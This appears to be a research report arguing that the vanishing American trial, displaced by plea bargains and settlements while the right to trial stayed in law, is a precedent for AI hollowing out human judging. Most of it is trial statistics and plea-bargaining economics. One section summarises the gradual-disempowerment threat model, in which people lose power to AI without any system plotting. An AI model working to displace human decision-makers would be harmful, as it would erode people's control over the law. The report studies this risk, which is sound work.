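# The vanishing trial as a precedent for AI replacing human judgment

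## The comparison and its argument

The vanishing trial is lawyers' name for a long decline in the share of court cases that end in a trial. In *Judicial Role in Transition*, Alberstein and Amir (2025) describe it as a turn toward settlements and plea bargains and away from the judge's verdict. They say it began in common law countries, such as England and the United States, where law grew largely out of judges' decisions. The US Constitution still guarantees the right to a trial, yet only about 2 percent of federal criminal cases now reach one. This decline is therefore a possible precedent for a change in which AI systems take over deciding cases while people keep a legal right to a human judge.

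A defendant in a federal criminal case has a constitutional right to a jury, but if the defendant pleads guilty in return for a shorter sentence, no jury hears the evidence. Suppose that a litigant in a civil dispute, who has a right to a judge, receives a ruling that a judge signed but a language model wrote, and that the judge changed little or nothing. This second case is hypothetical but plausible. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) reports that some US federal judges have used AI, openly and less openly, to research case law and draft opinions. Both people held their right throughout, yet neither got what it promised. The defendant at least agreed to give up the jury, whereas the litigant may never learn that a model wrote the ruling and so may never have the chance to agree or refuse.

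### Rights on paper and rights in use

A trial is a hearing at which the two sides of a case present evidence and arguments, and a jury or a judge then decides who wins. A jury is a group of ordinary citizens who serve for that one case (twelve in a federal criminal trial). In a jury trial, the judge runs the hearing and explains the law, but the jurors decide what happened and whether the defendant is guilty. A trial that a judge decides alone is called a bench trial.

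Most cases end without a trial. In a plea bargain, a defendant pleads guilty in exchange for a lighter charge or sentence. In a settlement, the parties to a civil case agree on terms, often a payment, and no court decides who was right. Judges often press for such agreements. *Vanishing Legal Justice* (Alberstein and Amir, 2025) describes a Tel Aviv judge who warned that a trial could go either way and then began to name sums: "would 110,000 work? Or 100,000?"

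A guilty plea is also a waiver, a legally valid choice not to use a right. American courts accept a guilty plea only if it is knowing and voluntary, which roughly means that the defendant understands what they are giving up and that nobody has improperly forced them. The prospect of a much heavier sentence after a trial does not by itself count as force. But Anjelica Hendricks, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, argues in Judicature's *Plea Bargains Efficient or Unjust* that defendants now waive so many rights that courts should question whether their pleas are knowing and voluntary.

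Having a right can therefore mean two things. A formal right is the right as the law states it, whether or not anyone can afford to use it. An effective right is one that people can use at a bearable cost and that changes outcomes when they use it. Suppose a builder owes a customer $8,000, but taking the claim to trial would cost the customer $15,000 in lawyers' fees, which they could not recover even if they won. The customer has a formal right to a trial but not an effective one, because winning would leave them $7,000 worse off than dropping the claim.

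A right can be ineffective because using it is too risky or because using it makes no difference. For a defendant who pleads guilty, going before a jury would risk too many extra years in prison, even if he could afford the trial. A litigant whose ruling is drafted by a machine may be able to reach a judge quickly and cheaply, but having a judge makes no difference.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power to AI slowly, whereas warnings about such a loss usually involve a sudden event, such as a system escaping its developers' control. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Some human influence is explicit, like voting or choosing what to buy, but the rest is easy to overlook. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers,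 so its leaders have a reason to educate them and keep them willing to cooperate. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders.

If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, that reason weakens, and so do explicit controls such as voting. This happens if each firm or ministry picks the better tool and those that hold out lose ground, even if no AI system plots anything. The closest existing case in the paper is the rentier state, a country that lives on oil or similar revenue. Its government depends less on taxing its citizens and can give them less attention. The thesis has critics, but its central mechanism is clear enough to apply elsewhere.

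Kulveit and colleagues give the legal system only three short paragraphs. They observe that the laws setting out people's rights and the state's duties are "created, interpreted, and enforced by humans". Elsewhere they add that officials use discretion in applying even rigidly worded laws. AI could come to draft legislation, interpret it and perhaps decide cases. They expect two kinds of harm: people would have less say in making and applying the law, and the law might become too complex for them to deal with directly. They also imagine politicians who still formally decide, but who ask AI systems what to pass, how to word it and even what the law currently is. Kolt calls this loss of human influence over courts and legislation "legal disempowerment" and wants researchers who work on making AI follow the law to treat it as a core problem.

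The three paragraphs do not mention juries, although juries fit the thesis well. A government that has to convince twelve citizens before it can punish someone depends on those citizens. Once nearly all convictions came from guilty pleas, the government mostly stopped depending on them, without any AI being involved. It still depends on them to the extent that both sides bargain over what a jury would probably have done.

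### The argument in five premises

The comparison can be set out as an argument:

1. Trials in the United States became rare while the right to a trial stayed in force.
2. Choices that made sense for each person who made them, under pressure from costs, did much of this.
3. Human adjudicators now face the same conditions, with AI as the cheaper alternative.
4. A human role can lose its content while its title and signature remain.
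5. The loss matters, and it is hard to reverse.

Conclusion: AI could displace human judgment in the deciding of cases without any law abolishing it.

The conclusion is only about what could happen, and the first four premises would be enough to support it. The fifth premise is meant to explain why people should care.

The second premise is deliberately hedged with "much of this" because defendants and litigants choose between options whose terms they do not set. Legislators, prosecutors and court administrators set most of those terms, and they have caseloads to get through. Alberstein and Amir find that efficiency has largely come to mean settlement, with little or no attention to how the parties reach it.

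The argument depends mostly on the claim that human adjudicators now face the same conditions. That claim holds only if human decisions are slow or expensive, there is a substitute that people will accept, and the people choosing between them are affected by the delay or expense. The substitute is no longer hypothetical. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model the same cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments by Spamann and Klöhn, under nearly identical conditions, and the model followed the law more accurately than the judges did. But *Judge AI* also notes that the model's strict rule-following closely matched that of a group of students, whom hardly anyone would think qualified to be judges. Following precedent closely may therefore be a different skill from judging well.

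Judges are also already using AI. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports a survey of a random sample of federal judges by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues. Of the 112 who responded, more than 60 percent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. Only 30 percent had used one for legal research, though, and even that falls short of using AI to decide cases.

The pressure on courts to adopt AI is harder to establish. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes how companies that would prefer to keep human employees may have to replace them, because more automated rivals would otherwise undercut them. No rival can put a court out of business this way. Any pressure on courts must come from backlogs, budgets and impatient litigants, which are also roughly what pushed them toward pleas and settlements.

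The same paper also suggests, more hopefully, that law could preserve commitments to human participation under such pressure. Some commitments of this kind already exist. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) finds no court system today in which AI replaces human judges, and quotes a May 2025 statement by European administrative judges that AI "should never replace human judges". But the history of the jury weakens this hope. Few legal commitments are stronger than a constitutional right, yet the right to a jury did not keep juries in use, even though they remained lawful.

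Human decision-making could disappear in two ways. People may bargain it away, as defendants bargain away jury trials, or they may keep their role but stop making the decisions. The history of the trial is direct evidence only for the first possibility, because juries that do sit still weigh the evidence themselves. The second possibility needs support from other evidence.

Some of the argument comes from ordinary practice in judges' chambers. In *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* (South Carolina Law Review), Blass (2022) borrows a test from computer science. Two systems are behaviorally equivalent if a given observer cannot tell them apart. Suppose one program adds 47 and 85 column by column, the way children learn to, and another adds one to the first number and subtracts one from the second, eighty-five times. The programs are equivalent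 to a user who sees only the answer, 132, but not to a programmer who wonders why the computer has slowed down.

A judge may take a law clerk's draft order into her office and sign it unchanged. She may have read it closely and agreed with every word, or she may not have read it at all. The order binds the parties either way, and nobody outside the room can tell whether she read it. Blass imagines a computer program in the clerk's place, with the judge signing its output in the same way.

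On Blass's account, an appeal would often miss the difference between a judge and a machine that replaces one. If the appeals process is the observer, a change counts only when a party could appeal because of it, and higher courts let many mistakes stand as "harmless errors", errors that did not affect the result. If the observer is society at large, including litigants, journalists and the public, no replacement is ever fully equivalent, because someone will notice a difference and care about it. Blass reaches this conclusion even while assuming that the machine could reproduce a judge's decisions perfectly, so better AI would not solve the problem.

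*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026), a comparison of AI in the courts of Brazil, China and the United States, quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as predicting that human judges will "be around for a while" and, with equal confidence, that AI will significantly affect judicial work, particularly in trial courts. Both predictions can come true if the role is hollowed out, so that judges remain but no longer do a good part of the judging.

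The remaining questions are whether the loss matters and whether it would last. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give one reason it might matter: people who judge should be open to being judged in turn, as jurors are and machines are not. On whether it would last, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a spiral: institutions treat human deliberation as a bottleneck and delegate more to AI, people lose the capacity to do the work, and eventually they cannot contest what the machines decide. This is a conjecture about the year 2049. A milder version is easier to believe. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that they think machines will take over, and people learn to try and decide cases by doing it. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the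 Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, warns of lock-in even in mixed systems, where AI assists a judge like a permanent clerk or decides small cases that a human can review on appeal.

### Who has come near the argument

*Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) predicted that AI would both encourage and benefit from a preference for standardized decisions over discretion. The paper is about how the values people bring to courts might shift until a machine's way of deciding seems normal.

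Blass comes nearer on the history. Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 to limit judges' discretion and make sentences more uniform. According to Blass, the Act unexpectedly led most defendants to take plea deals, because the reformers had thought about judges but not about how more certain sentences would change the choices of prosecutors and defendants. This probably overstates the Act's effect. Guilty pleas already ended most federal prosecutions before 1984, so the Act can help explain their later rise but not the practice itself. Blass uses this episode and two others to warn anyone who wants to automate courts. In the other two, judges used risk scores meant for bail and probation decisions to set prison terms, and limits on payouts for pain and suffering led to much larger awards for economic losses. In all three, the side effects appeared in a part of the system that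 nobody had meant to change. Blass draws a good lesson about unintended consequences, but does not claim that AI will displace judges as plea deals displaced juries.

Scholars of the vanishing trial have started to connect it to AI. In *The Law*, the closing chapter of their book, Alberstein and Amir (2025) observe that where most disputes end before anyone files a lawsuit, the role of law has become so hard to see that one might claim AI could just as well replace it. They also find that such legal systems may be the most open to AI-based dispute resolution. They do not treat that as settled, and go on to discuss how courts could use AI to serve individual litigants better. In *The Vanishing Third Party*, Rabinovich-Einy traces automated dispute resolution back to online procedures and, before them, to the growth of alternatives to court.

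None of these works states or defends the whole argument. This report combines its five premises from separate literatures on vanishing trials, AI in the courts and gradual disempowerment.

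## How the trial became rare while the right to it stayed

*The Vanishing Trial* (2004), by Marc Galanter, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, is the best-known count of trials. It found that 11.5 percent of federal civil cases ended in a trial in 1962, but only 1.8 percent in 2002. The number of trials fell too, by about 60 percent from the mid-1980s.

Galanter relied on figures that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes every year. The series starts in 1962, the earliest year with comparable data, but the decline began earlier. *Going, going, but not quite gone* (Smith and MacQueen, 2017) puts the share at about 20 percent in 1938. *A Grin without a Cat* (Galanter and Frozena, 2014) cites Massachusetts state records that go back further, in which jury trials fell from 11 percent of civil filings in 1925 to under 3 percent in 2000.

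### Federal courts

The table below extends the federal civil series to the year ending in September 2025. The totals for 1962 and 1985 come from Smith and MacQueen, and the later rows from U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. The split for 1962 is calculated from percentages in Galanter and Frozena.

| Year | Civil cases closed | Trials | Bench trials | Jury trials | Share reaching trial |
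|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 50,320 | 5,802 | about 3,040 | about 2,760 | 11.5% |
| 1985 | 268,070 | 12,529 | 6,276 | 6,253 | 4.7% |
| 1995 | 229,325 | 7,443 | 3,317 | 4,126 | 3.2% |
| 2005 | 270,973 | 3,899 | 1,289 | 2,610 | 1.4% |
| 2015 | 274,362 | 2,968 | 877 | 2,091 | 1.1% |
| 2025 | 407,379 | 1,681 | 499 | 1,182 | 0.4% |

Between 1962 and 1985, the number of federal civil trials more than doubled, but the number of cases grew fivefold, so the share that went to trial fell by more than half. Even if the courts had held as many trials in 2002 as in 1962, the share would have fallen to a little over 2 percent. Growth in the caseload therefore accounts for most of the drop Galanter reported. It does not explain the decline after 1985, because federal courts closed about as many civil cases in 2015 as in 1985 but held less than a quarter as many trials.

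The 0.4 percent for 2025 is somewhat misleading. According to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts––Civil Cases Terminated, by District and Action Taken*, one district, northern Florida, closed 149,259 cases that year, and only 11 of them reached trial. It was handling a huge group of lawsuits over defective earplugs, which CPR's *MDL Cases Soar* describes. Without northern Florida, the national share would be about 0.65 percent. The number of trials, which is harder to distort, recovered from a pandemic low of 1,365 in 2020 to 2,121 in 2022 but has dropped every year since, U.S. Courts figures show.

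Criminal trials declined later. By Smith and MacQueen's figures, between 15 and 20 percent of federal criminal cases went to trial from the end of the Second World War until the early 1980s. The share was 6 percent by 2000 and under 3 percent by 2010. A U.S. Courts table, *Criminal Defendants Disposed of*, lists 82,042 defendants for the year to September 2025, of whom 75,151 pleaded guilty and 1,555 (1.9 percent) went to trial. Most of the rest had their cases dismissed. Immigration cases lower the trial rate because they accounted for two-fifths of the defendants but only 81 trials. Among all other defendants, about 3 percent went to trial.

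Trial rates also vary widely by district. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials in Each Circuit and District* covers only people who were convicted and sentenced. In fiscal 2025, 17.7 percent of those sentenced in the District of Columbia had gone to trial, compared with 0.4 percent in western Texas.

All these counts use a broad definition of a trial. The Administrative Office counts any contested proceeding before a judge or jury "at which evidence is introduced". The civil series also includes every case that reached a trial, even if the parties settled before it ended. Galanter and Frozena note that in the years up to 2002, nearly a fifth of the cases that reached trial ended before the trial was complete.

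Another official series counts trials even more loosely. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* gives 15 completed trials per judgeship for the year to June 2026, the same as a year earlier. That figure appears to include hearings on side questions, such as whether to grant a temporary injunction. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts—Civil and Criminal Trials Resulting in Verdicts or Judgments* separates these out for the year to September 2025. Only 3,225 of 10,151 "trials" concerned the civil claim or the criminal charge itself, or fewer than five per judgeship.

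### State courts

State courts matter more than federal ones for this question because they hear most cases. In 1999 their main trial courts received about 28 times as many civil cases and 82 times as many criminal cases as the federal courts, according to *Examining Trial Trends in State Courts* (Ostrom, Strickland and Hannaford-Agor, 2004), a study for the National Center for State Courts. The study used records for 1976 to 2002 from 23 states for criminal cases and 22 for civil cases. It could include only states that had kept the records, but those states held nearly 60 percent of the population. Both the number and the rate of jury trials fell in almost all of them.

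Comparing trial numbers between states is risky because states count trials differently. Arizona counts a jury trial once the questioning of possible jurors begins, while Indiana counts one only if it ends in a verdict.

Comparing national estimates over time is risky too. The National Center for State Courts' *Volume and Frequency of Jury Trials in State Courts* estimates that state courts held 125,222 jury trials in 2019. Ostrom and colleagues give about 88,000 for 1999, but their estimate left out the lower courts that handle minor cases and hold many jury trials, so the difference is not evidence of a rise. Comparisons within the newer research show a decline. *Jury Trials Dwindle In State Courts; Fall Started Before COVID* (Karp, 2024) reports that 2021 had fewer than half as many jury trials as 2019 and a third as many as 2007. The pandemic explains much of the later drop, but not the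 decline before 2019.

In Oregon, 0.26 percent of all cases in 2025 ended in a jury trial and 1.63 percent in a bench trial, according to the Oregon Judicial Department's *State Trial Courts Cases Tried Analysis*. These totals include matters such as juvenile cases, which had no jury trials. But the jury trial rate was no higher among ordinary civil cases in 2024, when the department counted 132 jury trials in 59,909 cases.

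As trials have become rarer, fewer Americans report having served on a jury. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Jury service boosts public trust in courts but fewer Americans are serving* reports that in surveys before 2020, an average of 9 percent of adults said they had served in the past five years. In 2025, 4 percent said so.

### Judges lost trials too

In federal civil cases, bench trials, which a judge decides alone, have declined proportionally more than jury trials. Galanter and Frozena (2010), in an earlier version of *A grin without a cat*, found that by 2009 the number of jury trials had fallen to 41 percent of its 1984 level and the number of bench trials to 15 percent. In the 2025 figures, jury trials are at 19 percent of their 1985 number and bench trials at 8 percent. These figures do not fit a history in which professional judges pushed out amateur jurors and machines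 are next to push out the judges.

State courts followed a different pattern. Galanter and Frozena report that across the 22 states with civil records, jury trials fell by 32 percent between 1976 and 2002, while bench trials fell by only 7 percent. Bench trials still ended between 10 and 14 percent of civil cases in Florida, California and Texas in 2015, which Smith and MacQueen attribute to home foreclosures. The steep fall in bench trials may therefore be peculiar to the federal courts, but it still shows that a loss of faith in jurors cannot be the whole explanation. In federal courts, it became rare for either a jury or a judge to hear evidence in public and decide a case on it.

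Some cases end with neither a trial nor a settlement, because the judge dismisses them or grants summary judgment, a ruling that the facts not in dispute already determine who wins. Lawyers used to overlook these rulings when they said that 5 percent of cases go to trial and the other 95 percent settle. Hadfield (2004), in *Where Have All the Trials Gone?*, checked the official records of how federal civil cases ended in 2000 against the courts' electronic files. For the most ambiguous categories, the records were wrong up to 70 percent of the time. After she corrected them, settlements made up a smaller share of outcomes in 2000 than in the 1970 data. Rulings without a trial had replaced trials, mainly bench trials.

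Hadfield calls these conclusions "suggestive only", with good reason. She compared corrected figures for 2000 with uncorrected ones for 1970, so the real change could be quite different if the older records were just as unreliable. In *The Vanishing Trial*, his testimony to the US Senate, Galanter (2005) says that settlements, summary judgments and private alternatives to court have all grown. But Hadfield's basic point is hard to dismiss, since Galanter and Frozena report that summary judgments now end far more federal civil cases than trials do.

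A litigant who loses on summary judgment still gets a decision from a human judge, who works from written filings and does not hear witnesses. The decline of criminal trials is therefore a better precedent for people bargaining away human judgment than the decline of federal civil trials. But a ruling based on written filings is also the kind that a language model can most easily draft.

Some hearings moved elsewhere. Galanter and Frozena point to the growth of trial-like proceedings in government agencies, private arbitration and large organizations, and suggest thinking of the decline as "displacement or migration". People still decide those cases, but usually with less evidence and less deliberation, and without jurors or spectators.

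### The right on paper

The constitutional text did not change as trials became rare. *To Know Courts Is to Love Them* (2026), an article about public trust in courts, cites the same two guarantees a lawyer would have cited in 1938. The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants an "impartial jury", and the Seventh preserves jury trial in federal civil suits over more than twenty dollars, a threshold unchanged since 1791. Bench trials depend more on ordinary rules of procedure, but no one abolished those either.

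The formal right to a jury trial grew stronger for those who use it, even as jury trials declined. In *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968), the Supreme Court required states to offer a jury to people facing serious criminal charges. *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) required those juries to be unanimous to convict. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) extended the right to a jury to people whom the federal securities regulator accuses of fraud and wants to fine.

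The Court acknowledged as much in two cases decided on the same day in March 2012. In *Missouri v. Frye*, prosecutors had offered Galin Frye, charged with driving with a revoked license, a deal with a 90-day sentence. His lawyer never told him about the offer, and it expired. Frye pleaded guilty without a deal, and the judge sentenced him to three years. In *Lafler v. Cooper*, Anthony Cooper had shot a woman and turned down an offer of 51 to 85 months in prison. His lawyer had allegedly told him that prosecutors could not prove he meant to kill her, because he had hit her below the waist. A jury convicted him, and he received a sentence of 185 to 360 months.

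The Court held, five to four in each case, that the Sixth Amendment right to a competent lawyer covers plea bargaining. The objection in *Lafler* was that Cooper had suffered no legal wrong because he had received a fair trial. Justice Anthony Kennedy answered for the majority that criminal justice had become "a system of pleas, not a system of trials". He noted that guilty pleas produced 97 percent of federal convictions and 94 percent of state ones. (The federal figure for 2025 is 98 percent.) In effect, the Court treated the jury trial that the Constitution guaranteed Cooper as his injury. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that the Court had raised plea bargaining from "a necessary evil" to a constitutional entitlement.

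### Displacement without abolition

Displacement without abolition happens when an institution loses most of its work to someone else or to a different procedure, while the law that creates it stays in force. Federal criminal trials fit this definition well. Courts convict more than 75,000 people a year, nearly all without a trial, although the Sixth Amendment has not changed. Federal civil trials fit it clearly only from the mid-1980s. Before then, courts held more trials each decade, but the number of cases grew faster.

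Institutions can also lose their work through legislation, but no comparable vote made the American trial rare. In the early twentieth century, American state legislatures moved most workplace injury claims from juries to compensation boards. In 1933, the British Parliament limited the right to a civil jury in England to a short list of claims such as libel and fraud. Opponents of these changes had a bill to fight and legislators to blame.

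An institution can also fall out of use because people stop wanting what it offers. In 1818 an English court accepted that Abraham Thornton, who was accused of murder, could demand trial by battle, long after the practice had died out. His accuser, the dead woman's brother, declined to fight, and Parliament abolished the right the following year. Trial by battle had not been displaced in the sense meant here, because hardly anyone would have chosen it even if doing so had put them at no disadvantage.

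Trial statistics alone cannot show whether jury trials became rare because people stopped wanting them. Criminal defendants probably still wanted trials, because otherwise prosecutors would have little reason to offer them plea bargains. Civil cases are harder to classify. Two companies that settle a contract dispute may well prefer the settlement even to a free trial, and no count of trials can show how many do.

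## Why individually sensible bargains removed most trials

A defendant can want a trial and still have good reason to give it up. Suppose a man faces ten years in prison if a jury convicts him, and his lawyer puts the chance of conviction at 40 percent. His expected sentence, the average over many such trials, is four years. If the prosecutor offers him two years for a guilty plea, he should accept unless he likes to gamble.

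The calculation is the same if he is innocent, because it depends on how the evidence will look to a jury. He doesn't have to confess, because since *North Carolina v. Alford* (1970) American judges can accept guilty pleas from defendants who insist they did nothing wrong. Some innocent people do plead guilty. The Texas Public Policy Foundation (2020) cites an audit of drug cases in Harris County, Texas, which found at least 298 people who had taken plea deals before laboratory tests found none of the drugs named in the charges.

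### Why defendants do not refuse together

Suppose a hundred defendants are in this man's position, and the prosecutor has the staff to try only five of them. If all hundred accept her offer, they serve 200 years in total. If all hundred refuse and she drops the cases she cannot try, five go to trial and expect four years each, which is 20 years in total, or 0.2 years per defendant. But if only one man refuses, she has enough staff to try him, so he expects four years instead of two.

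*The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2010) treats plea bargaining as a collective action problem. Defendants would do better as a group if they all refused to plead guilty, but each has a reason to accept a deal. The paper compares them to unarmed soldiers facing an enemy with a single bullet. The soldiers could overpower him by charging together, so he threatens to shoot whoever charges first.

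This differs a little from the prisoner's dilemma, in which betraying your partner is the better choice whatever the partner does. Here, a defendant does better by refusing if enough others refuse. Suppose the prosecutor picks her five trials at random from those who turn her down. If eleven of the hundred defendants refuse, each has a five in eleven chance of a trial and an expected sentence of about 1.8 years, less than the two years on offer. Other defendants would then want to refuse too.

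According to Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, a prosecutor can prevent this by following a priority list instead of choosing defendants at random. The list can be as simple as a known habit of trying the most serious charges first. The five defendants at the top know that she will try them if they refuse a plea bargain, so they plead guilty. Five others then move to the top and plead guilty too. She eventually convicts all hundred defendants without a trial.

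Defendants who saw this coming would struggle to organize against it. Most have never met, and a prosecutor can start bargaining with suspects before charging them. They cannot sign an enforceable contract to hold out. A public defender's office represents many of them at once, but it owes loyalty to each client separately, and the clients at the top of the list do better by pleading guilty. Some offices have gone on strike anyway, by taking every case of one type to trial. A New York public defender told the legal scholar Albert Alschuler that this had once worked in forgery cases, which prosecutors had begun to treat as worse than robbery. A Manhattan prosecutor told him that a few stiff sentences would soon end any strike.

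Simple Justice's *Plea Bargaining 201* (2009), a post on a criminal law blog, objects that the theory leaves out the defense lawyer, who knows how few cases the prosecutor can try and should bargain accordingly. This is a fair point about clients well down the list, but it does not help those at the top. Defense lawyers can also be short of time. In the courts that *Legal aid eligibility and court outcomes* (2026) examines, having a private lawyer rather than a publicly funded one lowered the chance of a guilty plea by five percentage points. The study suggests that publicly funded lawyers rely on pleas to get through their caseloads.

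The 0.2 years is the weakest figure in the example because it assumes that the state would let 95 of every 100 defendants go, which Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar themselves think unlikely. They expect that without plea bargains the state would spend more on prosecutors or make trials cheaper, and defendants as a group might be no better off. Even without that figure, the example can explain why trials disappeared, because each plea frees the prosecutor to threaten somebody else, so one defendant's sensible decision weakens the position of the next.

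### The trial penalty

The trial penalty is the extra punishment a defendant faces for being convicted at trial instead of pleading guilty. In the example it is eight years, and the prosecutor influences both the sentence after trial and the sentence under a plea. Ortman (2019), in *Second-Best Criminal Justice*, borrows an illustration from legal scholar John Pfaff. Someone who used a gun in a drug deal may face a mandatory minimum of thirty years, which the judge cannot go below. A prosecutor who offers to "make the gun disappear" from the charges can frighten most defendants into pleading guilty.

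Some countries limit how much a defendant can gain by pleading guilty. In England, a guilty plea can reduce a sentence by at most a third (Brown, *The Perverse Effects of Efficiency in Criminal Process*, 2014), so a defendant who would get six years after a trial would get at least four by pleading guilty. The American federal guidelines contain a similar discount, but it does little to limit what a defendant can gain, because prosecutors can add or drop charges depending on whether the defendant pleads guilty.

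When a judge requires bail, a defendant who cannot pay must wait for trial in jail, and pleading guilty may be the quickest way out. *The causal impact of bail on case outcomes for indigent defendants* (2017) estimated that for every hundred defendants who had to post bail only because they came before a stricter judge, there were 34 additional guilty pleas or convictions.

The best recent measurement of the trial penalty comes from *The Trial Penalty in Connecticut* (2026), a joint project of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and the state's public defenders. Defense lawyers reported on cases they had taken to a verdict between July 2015 and June 2020, and researchers at the University of Connecticut compared each result with the best offer the same defendant had turned down. Most studies can only compare defendants who went to trial with others who pleaded guilty.

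Juries or judges convicted 138 of the defendants, and 85 of these (62 percent) received a longer sentence than their best plea offer. On average, the 138 sentences were 87 percent longer than the offers. One man, called Christopher in the study, faced charges over a shooting and two probation violations. He turned down a deal for eight years in prison and received a 32-year sentence after his trial.

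The study may overstate the penalty. The lawyers supplied 704 cases, but only 164 contained enough information to use, and the lawyers may have kept better records of cases that ended badly. The study's average penalty of 6.5 years across all 164 cases can be reproduced only by counting each of the 26 acquittals as zero, yet a defendant who turns down a ten-year offer and is acquitted has saved ten years. If the acquitted defendants had turned down offers of the study's average length, 14.5 years, the correct average penalty would be closer to four years.

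Much of the dispute over the size of the penalty is about when to measure it. In the example, a defendant who has lost at trial gets ten years, five times the two he was offered. Before the trial, his expected sentence is four years, only twice the offer. If his chance of conviction were 15 percent, his expected sentence would be a year and a half, and trial would be the better choice, even though he would still get five times the offer if he lost.

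Studies that compare sentences after conviction tend to find large penalties for going to trial. Ortman cites Andrew Kim's analysis of federal sentences from 2006 to 2008, which put the penalty at 64 percent. He also cites research on five states by Nancy King and colleagues, which found that in Maryland, people whom juries convicted of distributing heroin got sentences 350 percent longer than those who pleaded guilty.

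*To Plea or Not to Plea* (Abrams and Fackler, 2016) used more than 300,000 felony cases from North Carolina to examine the plea decision as a defendant faces it before trial. Refusing a plea lowered the chance of imprisonment by five to seven percentage points but lengthened the expected sentence. Refusing is therefore often the better choice for a defendant who cares most about staying out of prison, while accepting is usually better for one who fears a long sentence. For several white-collar crimes, refusing also shortened the expected sentence. This fits the argument of *Sentencing Stats Show That the Trial Penalty Is Substantially Overstated* (Hafetz and Allenbaugh, 2025), which concerns white-collar cases.

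Abrams had earlier found that defendants in Chicago would on average get shorter sentences by going to trial. Kim disputed that result, and Abrams and Fackler answer that Kim confused the penalty before trial with the penalty after conviction. Their own estimates are not secure either, because people who choose a trial differ from people who plead guilty in ways that court records do not show. To correct for this, they used how often the lawyers had dealt with the judge before, since lawyers who can predict a judge find it easier to agree on a plea. With this correction, they found a clear trial penalty across the state, but not in the cases where the method should have worked best.

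None of these sentence comparisons captures charge bargaining well. If the prosecutor drops the gun charge in return for a plea, the record shows an unarmed drug deal, with no sign of the thirty years. Partly for this reason, Ortman thinks the full penalty is often overwhelming. *Trials and Tribulations*, Johnson's review of the research, also concludes that existing estimates are probably too low.

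Some people reject the word "penalty" altogether. Grunwald's *Distinguishing Plea Discounts and Trial Penalties* describes three camps of scholars: one sees coercion in the gap between plea and trial sentences, another sees a harmless discount for pleading guilty, and a third sees no real difference between a discount and a penalty. Many federal judges prefer to call it a discount, according to New York Law Journal's *Judge Rakoff's Sentencing Shot Across the Bow*. The label doesn't change the choice for a man facing two years or ten, but it does matter to whether he has been treated unfairly. "Penalty" seems the better word for most American cases, because "discount" treats the trial sentence as the standard for what defendants deserve, which is odd when only about one convicted defendant in fifty receives it.

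### Quicker convictions, more cases

Plea bargaining is usually explained as relief for courts that could not keep up with a growing number of cases. Brown suspects that it also increased the number of cases. He borrows the idea of a rebound effect from energy economics, in which people whose cars use less fuel may drive more because each mile costs less. Plea bargaining reduced the time and money needed to get a conviction. Prosecutors could have used the time they saved to check evidence more carefully, and governments could have saved money by employing fewer prosecutors. But prosecutors could also bring more cases, including weaker ones, and legislators could make more conduct criminal without paying for many more trials.

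The figures fit this account. Between 1974 and 2005, the number of local prosecutors in the United States grew by 59 percent, from about 17,000 to 27,000, while felony prosecutions rose from roughly 300,000 a year to more than a million, so each prosecutor brought about twice as many on average. Violent crime rose in the first half of that period and fell in the second.

Brown's best example is immigration, where federal prosecutors introduced an especially fast form of plea bargain. From 2006 to 2010, immigration crimes grew from 25 to 36 percent of federal cases, even though unauthorized migration was falling. By 2010, 99.4 percent of immigration convictions came from guilty pleas.

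Brown admits that such correlations do not show which way causation runs, but argues that anyone who rules out a rebound must believe that the demand for prosecutions does not depend on the resources each one takes. That argument is persuasive, but it leaves the size of the effect open, and he notes that rebounds in energy use seldom cancel the whole saving. Even a partial rebound would mean that quicker convictions relieve courts less than their supporters expect. It would also make the change hard to undo, since prosecutors would now be bringing a million felony cases a year on the assumption that nearly everyone will plead guilty.

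Ortman hypothesizes that policymakers will not adopt reforms that would add many trials. He calls this the "trial constraint" and acknowledges that he cannot prove it. His evidence is that the criminal trial rate has dropped almost without interruption for about a century, while crime and imprisonment have each risen and fallen. Even states that became more lenient did not obviously return to trials. The three states that cut imprisonment most between 2006 and 2014 had felony trial rates of 1.6 to 4.7 percent in 2014, compared with 6 to 12.1 percent in the three that increased it most.

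The government's obvious reason to avoid trials is money, because it pays for the judge, the prosecutor and often the defense lawyer. If a tenth of federal defendants had gone to trial in 2025, the courts would have tried about 8,200 people instead of 1,555. But a lack of capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because federal courts now hold fewer than five trials a year per judgeship on the main question in a case and could presumably fit in a few more. Ortman suggests that governments may also dislike trials because they can lose them, whereas every guilty plea counts as a win.

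### Is "efficiency" the right name for the cause?

Judges and lawyers have long attributed plea bargaining to heavy caseloads. In *Santobello v. New York* (1971), the Supreme Court warned that giving everyone a full trial would require many times as many judges and courtrooms. Heumann (1975), in *A Note on Plea Bargaining and Case Pressure*, tested this explanation on Connecticut's superior courts, which handled the state's more serious crimes. Between 1880 and 1954, trials made up an average of only 8.7 percent of outcomes there. The quietest court, in Tolland, closed about 34 cases a year, and the busiest, in Hartford, about 332. If heavy caseloads caused guilty pleas, the quiet courts should have tried a much larger share of their cases. But from 1910 onward, the three quietest courts and the three busiest had similar trial rates, and in many years the quiet ones tried a smaller share.

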